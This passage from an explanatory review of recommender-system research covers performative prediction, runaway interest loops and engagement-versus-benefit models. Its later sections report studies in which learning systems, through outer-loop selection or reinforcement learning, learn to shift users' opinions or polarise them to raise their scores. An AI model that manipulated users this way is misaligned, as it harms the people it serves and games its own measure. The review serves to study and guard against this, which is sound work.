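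The optimal point is $\theta = 0.167$. The app then forecasts that 66.7% will click, but only 63.3% do. Its forecasts are therefore wrong on average, yet its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the exaggerated forecast pushes both groups' click rates further from 50%, which makes their clicks easier to predict.

This matters for the claim that optimisation changes users, because a system that minimised its prediction error while accounting for its own influence would push people towards predictable behaviour, even with no reward for engagement. Ordinary retraining doesn't do this, because it treats each batch of data as given. It still moved the first group from 60% to 62.5%, but only as a side effect. The difference between the two points is also small when influence is weak, since Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$,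 under conditions much like those of their convergence theorem.

### Where the convergence theorem stops

The theorem assumes that the company sees everyone's response, but a company running a recommender never does. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study systems that learn outcomes only for the people they accept. They show that retraining on the observed cases alone can misdirect the process and undermine the convergence guarantee. The unshown bicycle-repair lesson is much like a rejected applicant, because the system doesn't observe the outcome in either case.

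Another assumption is that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, which is doubtful when users have habits. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of music playlists, where behaviour depends on the entire history of deployed models, not just the latest one. The paper lets the data depend on that history in any way. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data the sequence produced. This is a weaker kind of stability, because the models and the listeners may both keep changing.

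The theorem is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it requires the error to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, and a neural network's error generally is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This seems more realistic, since two networks with different parameters but identical predictions would show people the same things.

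Some newer results are more favourable to retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge even when a model's influence is strong, if the data contain a small signal that the model doesn't affect and the training is suitably normalised or regularised. Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters. In the minutes example with $\varepsilon = 1.1$, adding a penalty of $0.5\,\theta^2$ to the squared error makes the forecasts converge to 25. This forecast is wrong, because the person then watches 37.5 minutes, nearly four times as much as they would if left alone. An engineer can therefore infer very little about a model's effect on users from the fact that its parameters have stopped changing.

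A stable model may also fit current users and fail on new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an app can learn about new users from existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

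### Interests that grow with exposure

Performative prediction describes whole populations, as Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. To model one person over time, researchers have to add an internal state, such as the person's interests or attention span, and a rule for how recommendations change it.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, models how recommendations change a user's interests. It represents the user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive if the user likes the item. In the paper's simulations, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. A click raises interest in the item by a small amount $\delta$, and showing the item without getting a click lowers it by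 $\delta$.

When interest is 0, the chance of a click is 50%, and interest stays the same on average. When interest is 1, the chance is 73%, so each showing raises interest by about $0.46\,\delta$ on average. When interest is −1, each showing lowers it by the same average amount. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero once it is positive or negative.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert$, has no upper limit. The degeneracy is weak if the interests move arbitrarily far away but may come back, and strong if they move away permanently. The results carry over to bounded scales. In terms of clicks, an infinite interest corresponds to a probability that approaches 0 or 1.

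Weak degeneracy requires only some chance that interest rises when it is high and some chance that it falls when it is low, so interest that moved up or down by the toss of a fair coin would qualify. Strong degeneracy requires that interest move in bounded steps and that, when interest is extreme, the average step be outwards and larger than some fixed size.

The direction of that push is therefore the crux, and a simpler version in the paper makes this plain. If

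$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

then a positive $k$ makes interest grow exponentially, while a $k$ between −2 and 0 makes it settle at $-b/k$. With $k = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, an interest of 1 grows to 117 after fifty showings. With $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, it levels off at 2. Someone on their fiftieth cat video could be keener than ever or sick of cats, and only data on people can settle which.

In the simulations, $\delta$ for each item is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and the paper states that interest in every item then goes to plus or minus infinity. That can't be right for items with a negative $\delta$, because a click on one of them lowers interest and so pulls it back towards zero. Those items are degenerate only in the weak sense.

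If interests reinforce themselves, the recommender controls only how fast they become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user, 100 items and 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. Interests became extreme fastest by far under a system that always showed the items with the largest $\delta$. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly was second, followed by two standard learning algorithms that mix exploration with repeating what has worked so far. Random recommendation was slowest. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

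So better predictions made the problem worse in this model. Exploration helped only sometimes. Adding a little randomness to the system with exact knowledge made interests become extreme faster, because the system found items in which the user's interest grew more quickly. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the change.

A system can prevent degeneracy altogether only by limiting how often it shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items. One of the learning algorithms, which always tries unseen items first, stopped degenerating when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. The other, Thompson sampling, needed five new items at every step, as many as it showed. The two systems with perfect knowledge degenerated however fast the catalogue grew. Large video services receive plenty of uploads, but these help only if people see them, and in one of Kuaishou's tests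 OneRec-V2 sharply reduced views of new videos.

### Forgetting and resisting

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, asked whether the messiness of real behaviour would stop such a loop. Random noise in the user's interests does not stop it if the noise is as likely to raise interest as to lower it. Forgetting does. If a user loses interest in an item and starts afresh with probability $q$ at each step, average interest cannot exceed about

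$$\bar\delta\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change per showing, 0.005 in their simulations. Someone who starts afresh once in 100 steps has an average interest of at most 0.5, which corresponds to a click chance of about 62%. At once in 1,000 steps the limit is 5, or about 99%. People clearly do drop interests, so unlimited runaway is unrealistic. But the two values of $q$ describe a mild preference and something close to compulsion, and Khritankov and Pilkevich leave it to future work to estimate $q$ from real behaviour.

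*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) examines a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed while its recommendations are changing them. Under some conditions the recommender still learns the population's preferences, but algorithms that explore less can polarise users.

In all these models users simply react. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, consider users who know that content influences them and sometimes refuse to click for that reason. An opinion $x$ lies between −1 and 1. After a click on a recommendation $u$ it becomes

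$$x_{k} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion. After a refusal, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights are scaled up to add to 1.

Suppose someone firmly opposes a bill ($x_0 = -1$), the platform keeps recommending articles in favour of it ($u = 1$), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2. If this person always clicks, their opinion ends up at 0.5, moderately in favour. If they then stop clicking, it moves back towards −1, through −0.25, −0.63 and −0.81. Gradually quitting the platform therefore undoes the influence completely. A less drastic strategy is to click less whenever the drift exceeds some tolerance, which keeps the final drift within that tolerance and lets the person keep enjoying some of the content.

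However, this recovery follows partly from the model's assumptions. The equations always pull people back towards their original opinion when they stop clicking, and the analysis assumes that this pull is at least as strong as the weight on their latest opinion. If a recommender can permanently change what someone thinks, refusing to click afterwards won't undo the change. The analysis also treats any drift from the original opinion as a loss, even if a good article caused it.

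Resisting also takes effort. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user wants calm music for work but gets drawn into more exciting music, and the platform benefits from longer listening. If the exciting music keeps the user listening for twelve songs and the calm music for four, the platform gains more from the exciting music unless the user starts it less than a third as often as the calm music. Users with the weakest self-control therefore have to show the most restraint. Users may do better as a group. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, users who coordinate get recommendations that suit them better, and that a platform that values accurate personalisation also benefits.

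### Longer sessions and worse-off users

An accurate model of what people do would still mislead a company if people do things they don't want to do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest hoped someone would take it away. They assume the platform wants to make its users happy, so that greed can't explain the results.

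In this model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as what the person really wants. A session is a sequence of items. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self while it remains interested, and takes time the person could have spent on something else worth $W$. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$, and otherwise has had enough.

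Having had enough doesn't end the session. With probability $p$ an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content and $q$ its span. The expected net benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

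The first term in each expression covers the part of the session the person wanted, and the second covers the part after they had had enough. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative, it does not open it, and both quantities are zero.

With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and no moreishness at first, the person watches 5 items on average and has a net benefit of 5. The company then changes its ranking, and the average session grows to 6 items.

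One possible reason is that the new selection holds the person's real interest for longer, with $q$ up from 0.80 to 0.83, which raises the net benefit to 6. Alternatively, the new selection may be harder to stop watching, with $p$ up from 0 to 0.5. The person then still wants 5 items but watches 6, and the net benefit is 4. The average session is equally long in both cases, so a company that measures only session length would adopt either change.

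If the company continues in the second direction, the figures develop as follows.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

In the model, engagement peaks at the point where the service has become worthless to the user. Just past that point, a user whose sessions run to ten items deletes the app. This fits the familiar observation that people who announce they are quitting are often among the heaviest users.

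Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, as in the table, or it can have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second can happen without an impulsive self. Suppose a cyclist can learn to fix a puncture from about two short videos worth 3 each, for a net benefit of 4, or from a padded series of five videos worth 1.5 each, for a net benefit of 2.5. Continuing to watch the series is rational at every point because the tyre is still flat, but the cyclist ends up worse off than with the short videos.

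### If people can leave

The user in this model can always leave, and their reflective self foresees how sessions will go, so nobody uses a service that makes them worse off than having none. The model can explain why people get much less out of an app than they could, but not why people use an app they would be better off without. That would require the user to misjudge their own future behaviour, or the impulsive self to open the app. Notifications and videos embedded in other sites may have that effect, since they reach people who never decided to visit.

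A company that cares about retention would do better than one that measures only session length, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Suppose half the users have $W = 1$, as before, and half have more rewarding alternatives, with $W = 1.5$. At $p = 0.5$, everyone uses the app for 6 items. At $p = 0.75$, the users with $W = 1.5$ quit. The average session length rises to 8 items among the remaining users but falls to 4 over all original users. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that companies watch for longer sessions combined with fewer users, as a sign of highly moreish content.

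Yandex's one-week test of Sona is encouraging by that standard, because the number of active users rose along with listening time. In the model, more people choose to use a service only if it has become more worthwhile for those who were undecided.

The need to retain users also doesn't fully align the company's interest with theirs. In the example with two groups, total viewing is highest at about $p = 0.63$, the most moreishness that the second group will tolerate. That group's net benefit is then zero, down from 2.5 without moreishness, and the first group's is 3.3, down from 5. The risk of losing users limits how moreish such a company makes its content, but the limit depends on the users closest to leaving, and everyone else gets the same content.

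If extended use depletes people's interest, a company that looks far enough ahead has more reason to limit use. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes this depletion and also assumes that poor recommendations drive a person's use to zero. Under these assumptions, suggesting a break may increase engagement in the long run.

### What anyone has measured

None of the central numbers in these models comes from observing users of a recommender. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data but simulated how applicants reacted to the bank's model. Jiang and colleagues drew their parameters at random and say that a main limitation is that interests are hidden. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open the empirical question of what properties content has on existing platforms, and also the question of what happens when habits form. Dean and colleagues found that research on recommenders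 had mostly used such models to anticipate and control effects on society, and much less to monitor what actually happens.

The moreishness $p$ looks like the easiest to estimate. The model sets the number of items someone watches beyond what they wanted equal to $p/(1-p)$, so if they want to watch five and watch six, $p$ is 0.5. Experiments have also found self-control problems with social media, which suggests that $p$ is above zero for at least some people. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that a company could test for moreishness without asking users anything, by inserting suggested breaks. If many people leave at the break, the content is moreish, because a break would release people who are merely hooked but hardly affect those who still want to watch. Likewise, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

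Defenders of engagement can reply that it usually tracks value, because people drop what bores them and return to what they like. In the model, longer sessions do mean happier users if no item is moreish and all items have equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the loss from maximising engagement is small if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if $p$ never exceeds 0.1 and values stay within 0.05 of 2, a user who could have had a net benefit of about 5 loses at most 0.73. Practitioners seem less sure that the conditions hold. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that ranking by predicted reactions "may or may not" serve value, and that this is why many systems also use other signals.

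A correlation between engagement and benefit in today's data does not establish that increasing engagement further will benefit users, because optimisation changes the content. Suppose that more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that $\bar v$ rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1. Engagement and net benefit then increase together until sessions reach 6.2 items and the net benefit reaches 6.5. A company that checked at any time up to that point would correctly conclude that engagement tracks value. If it kept increasing engagement on that basis, sessions would grow to 14.5 items and the net benefit would fall to zero.

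## Simulations of what the loop does to data and to users

Researchers can work out by hand what happens to one simplified user, but they need a simulation to study a thousand users whose recommender retrains every month. They program both the users and the recommender and let them interact. Unlike a company with real users, they know what every user really wants, because they specified it, and they can rerun the same users without the feedback loop.

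### Two film fans who look the same

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates contaminated data with two users. One likes dramas and horror films, and the other dramas and science fiction. By chance, the recommender shows both of them a drama first, and both rate it highly. It infers that they like dramas, recommends more of them and collects more high ratings. Every rating is sincere, but the recommender wrongly concludes that the two users have the same taste, because it never shows them the films they would disagree about. A recommender that chose at random would eventually show both of them a science-fiction film and find that only one of them likes it.

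Researchers call the result homogenisation, meaning that people with different tastes get more similar recommendations than their tastes justify. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt reported it in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), which simulated recommenders that learn from responses to their own recommendations. According to a summary by Krauth and colleagues, users became more alike than they needed to be to get the items they valued most.

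But the loop isn't the only possible cause, because some algorithms recommend much the same things to everyone, whatever data they learn from. Krauth and colleagues therefore compared two copies of one algorithm, matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. One copy learned from ratings of its own recommendations. The other also recommended what it predicted people would like, but it learned from ratings of randomly drawn items. Since the copies differed only in their training data, any difference in their results came from the loop.

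They measured homogenisation with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two users have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two users each receive ten recommendations and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

Krauth and colleagues ran the comparison in two simulated worlds. In the first, with users and films derived from MovieLens, a public set of real film ratings, the loop made recommendations more alike. In the second, which reproduced the simulation by Chaney and her co-authors, the copy that learned from random data made recommendations *more* alike than the copy that learned from its own data. The loop can't have caused the homogenisation in that world, and it seems to have reduced it. Krauth and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. The homogenisation observed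 in 2018 is not in dispute, but their result undermines the usual explanation that the loop caused it.

### Correcting the log

Even where the loop did not make users more alike, it made predictions less accurate. Krauth and colleagues propose to correct this by giving each rating a weight, which in its simplest form is

$$w_{ui} = \frac{1}{P(\text{user } u \text{ sees item } i)}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the recommender, given its current estimates of people's tastes, would recommend that item to that user. Suppose it recommends a drama to the science-fiction fan 90% of the time and a science-fiction film 10% of the time. After a hundred recommendations, the log holds 90 ratings of dramas with a weight of 1.11 each and 10 ratings of science fiction with a weight of 10 each. Both genres then have a total weight of 100, as if the user had seen them equally often. The service can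 keep favouring dramas without teaching the next model that the user cares for little else.

The method has the same weakness as YouTube's 2019 correction, because no weight can make up for an item that the system would never show. Such items are common in practice, since many services don't recommend the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues fill these gaps with the user's rating from when the item could still be recommended. This works if the user would give the same rating at any time, and they note that engineers could extend the method to tastes that change over time. But their causal diagram has no arrow from recommendations to tastes, so the guarantee no longer holds if recommendations change what people like, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues.

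In a test based on a variant of the 2018 simulation, with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 2.00 to 1.82, about 9%. The best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90. In the two worlds described above, a model trained on random data usually did even better.

The correction also reduced homogenisation in the MovieLens world, although its formula does not include similarity between users. It increased homogenisation in the world of the 2018 simulation. Both results make sense if the correction moves a model towards what it would have learned from random data. A company that corrects its data well may therefore get recommendations that are more accurate but also more alike.

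Real services can't always apply these weights, because some systems, such as Kuaishou's older one, provide no probability for each choice.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* draws more on real behaviour. The title refers to a finding in some earlier research that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating everyone's consumption on the same popular items. Other studies have found that individuals' consumption narrows too.

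The researchers used purchases that American volunteers had shared from their Amazon accounts and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first months of each data set and then simulated two years, retraining each recommender every month on what the simulated users had chosen.

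Each time a simulated user picks an item, they take one of the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, which the researchers call the adoption rate. Otherwise they choose from a pool of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar ones. Each user buys or plays as many items per day as the real person did.

The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly a person's consumption is spread over the items they consume. A listener who plays four artists five times each scores 0, while one who plays a favourite 17 times and three others once each scores 0.6. The researchers treat a higher score as less diversity.

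At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally spread their consumption more evenly. The effect was strong on Last.fm but mild and inconsistent on Amazon. Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated, most of all with the SpectralCF algorithm, where the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. In one comparison using SpectralCF, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. With SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the similarity between shoppers more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. On Last.fm, similarity between users rose by at most about 15%, and an algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's past choices slightly lowered it.

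When the researchers followed users over time at a fixed adoption rate, however, each person's consumption became steadily less even, with every recommender and in both data sets. They conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume, and that the gain in individual diversity, which resembles the paradox, is an illusion created by comparing end points.

The second part of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper reports the decline at all adoption rates, including zero, where simulated users never take a recommendation, so the recommender can't be narrowing their choices. The decline at zero must come from the rule users follow when they choose for themselves, which draws heavily on favourites, or from how the measure behaves as histories grow longer. The trend looks similar at higher adoption rates, so much of the decline there may have the same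 source.

The measure also captures how evenly plays are spread across artists, not how many artists they cover. Someone who plays only one artist, twenty times, scores 0, the same as someone who divides twenty plays equally among four. The researchers notice a related problem with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where the score improved mostly because listeners divided their plays differently among artists they already played.

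The result for collective demand is better supported, because it compares users who follow recommendations with users who don't. This comparison measures the recommender's overall effect, but it can't separate the effect of recommending popular items from the effect of retraining on users' responses. Separating them would require a control like the one Krauth and colleagues used, a recommender that learns from random data. The study's results still agree with the 2018 simulation that shoppers can become more alike, and its Last.fm results agree with Krauth and colleagues that this depends on the algorithm and the data.

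### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In the simulations above, the recommenders distort their own data as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a system would learn to change its data because doing so improves its score. They introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

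A recommender can lower its prediction error by making its users easier to predict, as in Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example. It can change who uses the service (covariate shift), for example by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away, or it can change what a given reader likes to click (concept shift). Neither shift is bad in itself. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes its own data, because fewer of the crashes it predicts then happen.

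Krueger and colleagues distinguish three ideas about a system's incentives that people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose moderate readers are harder to predict than partisans. Any recommender scored on accuracy then has an incentive to drive moderates away. A model trained only on the next click gets no signal about who comes back next month, so the incentive stays hidden. But if another procedure compares several such models after a month and keeps the most accurate, its choice depends on who came back, and the incentive is revealed. The system may still not drive moderates away, because predicting which articles would do so may be too hard.

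The practical point is that engineers can leave the score unchanged, alter only the training procedure, and get a system that behaves quite differently.

### What an outer loop did in the unit tests

To check this, Krueger and colleagues built two tiny problems they call unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and, if the first number has a variance of 1, lowers it by 1 in the next.

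The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. They trained the learner on the current round's reward alone, so it should defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperating gives up reward now for a more favourable situation later, so it stands for influencing users and counts as failing the test.

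Learners that used standard gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest score, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but a learner that happened to cooperate scored 0 while the defectors scored −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperator. Learners in large populations often failed, because a large population is more likely to contain a cooperator. Short intervals also give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

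One reason is that an outer loop can reward effects that take several rounds to appear. A control experiment used a different outer loop, which increased the total reward over each interval. Failures then occurred only when an interval lasted more than one round. Population-based training failed even with one-round intervals, apparently because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is already getting the benefit.

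A learner can still fail the test without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed in three of five such runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives the rewards for repeated cooperation (0) and repeated defection (−0.5), so it can estimate that cooperation is no worse than defection.

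The proposed remedy was to move the learners among copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. A learner that defects after a cooperator earns 0.5, while one that cooperates after a defector earns −1, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperators. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, except in small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20% in some settings.

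### A news recommender that changed its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Readers belong to different types, each with its own interests and its own loyalty to the service. At each step, one reader arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers change according to two rules: seeing a topic at the top always increases interest in it, and loyalty rises or falls depending on how much that type of reader likes the top article.

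The network was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, with no reward for getting more of them. In the outer-loop version, 20 networks competed, and the best replaced the worst every ten steps. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of readers faster, and their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

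An outer loop might increase drift simply because it speeds up learning, and more accurate recommenders have more influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, networks with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it, and above 60% they caused more. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could take advantage of the drift. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, so it can't be used to predict when the same effect would appear in a real service.

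Swapping didn't work here, although it had worked in the unit tests. This may be because readers in all the copies drift in similar ways, so a network that does well with altered readers does well in any copy it is moved to.

### Whether A/B tests act as an outer loop

A company that launches the winners of its A/B tests is doing something like population-based training. Even if the engineers trained every version only to predict the next click, the comparison will favour a version that happens to build a habit, because users with the habit return before the test ends and raise its score. The effect needn't be large, since Kuaishou reported gains of less than 1% in app stay time as successes, and a habit that nobody intended to build could produce a gain of that size.

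This is an argument from analogy, since Krueger and colleagues did not simulate A/B tests. The analogy is also inexact. Their outer loop compared 20 learners every ten steps for hundreds of steps, while a company compares a few versions over weeks. Engineers design those versions deliberately instead of varying them at random, and they can decline to launch a winning version they distrust.

A less obvious difference is how users move between tests. If a company assigns users to new groups for each test, those influenced by an earlier version are spread evenly across the groups, so no later version gets special credit for that influence. Swapping similarly prevents a cooperator from receiving the benefit of its own cooperation. A version's influence on users helps its result only if the effect appears before its own test ends. A one-week test can therefore favor a version that gets users into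 the habit of opening the app every evening, but it can hardly favor one that slowly changes their political or musical taste.

Longer tests weaken that protection. In a trial of several months, like the one Yandex plans for Sona, the new recommender has time to influence users gradually. If the company measures only engagement, any increase this causes will count in the recommender's favour.

### User tampering

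Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase its total reward over many steps, can reveal such incentives without an outer loop. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender trained this way might learn to change people's interests and beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) defined this problem and studied it experimentally in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

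They start from a diagram of causes. A recommendation $A$ affects the user's recorded behaviour $S$, which determines the reward $R$. That path, $A \to S \to R$, is the intended one, in which the system recommends something suitable and the person clicks. But behaviour also depends on opinions that the system never observes. Two students may both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because of an interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet they will respond differently to an article about the national government. Adding these hidden opinions, $\theta$, creates a second path:

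$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

Along this path, a recommendation changes what the user thinks, which changes how the user responds to later recommendations. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect opinions in a way that raises its expected reward. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions.

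Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that recommenders can't use the known remedies for a similar problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Most require that the data reveal nothing about the hidden quantity the system might interfere with. A recommender can't meet that condition because it has to learn people's interests from their behaviour. Another remedy would reward the system according to a fixed model of the user's earlier tastes. Someone who took up politics unprompted would then keep getting very few political articles.

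### The Q-learning experiment

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward for every click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule, in much simplified form, from research by Christopher Bail and co-workers on exposure to opposing views on social media.

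The system learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to the user, who had become more partisan. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, with the left-wing and right-wing posts swapped, and with partisan users who were not part of its training. With the centrist, whose opinions the rule doesn't affect, it recommended what the user already liked.

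A rough calculation shows why this can increase clicks. Suppose that, after seven exploratory posts, the system shows the strong-left user eight right-wing posts, and that these are enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to its limit of 75%. The system can expect 0.8 clicks from those eight posts and 11.25 from the fifteen left-wing posts that follow, about 12 in all. If it showed left-wing posts all 23 times, it could expect 9.2 clicks.

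The contrast between partisans and the centrist is good evidence that the system had found the causal link and wasn't just pushing everyone in one direction. A more direct test, based on the definition, would be to train a second system in a world without the link and compare the two.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that safer strategies exist but training still kept producing the unsafe one. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so this strategy also polarised partisans a little. Some of its reward may come from that polarisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward a system would lose by not changing users' opinions.

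### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such influence before launching a recommender, and train the system to avoid it.

The first part of their method is a model of users. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the lists of items the user has seen and the choices the user made. A fixed formula turns those estimates into a forecast of the next choice, and the network learns by comparing the forecast with the actual choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use the network to simulate a choice, add it to the history, estimate the preferences again and repeat.

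The second part is a standard for judging the predicted changes. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with and those the user would develop if the recommendations were random. They do not try to define good or bad changes. Instead, they use each set of preferences to value the items the user chose. If the items suit the user's changed preferences but would have had little value under the original ones, the recommender may have gained engagement by changing what the user prefers.

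The test used simulated users whose tastes, like the items, are directions on a circle. An item has the most value to a user whose taste points the same way, no value to one whose taste is at a right angle to it, and negative value to one whose taste points the opposite way. The users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the service to satisfy. They also choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can do better by shifting their tastes there.

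The researchers trained one pair of recommenders to increase engagement and another to increase the sum of engagement and the two reference scores. In each pair, one was myopic, considering only the next step, and the other used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The table gives the total value of the chosen items.

| Items valued by | Myopic, no penalty | Planning, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Planning, with penalty |
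|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time of choosing | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender got the most engagement, 7.49, but the same items were worth −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. Measuring engagement alone would have missed this. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less, so a short planning horizon reduces influence without preventing it.

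With the penalty, the planning recommender scored 5.28 by users' current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones. The improvement in the second score is less impressive because the recommender was trained partly to increase it. Another drawback is that users were choosing items that would have suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system shouldn't try to keep people's tastes fixed, and they include the random-recommendation score partly to allow for natural change.

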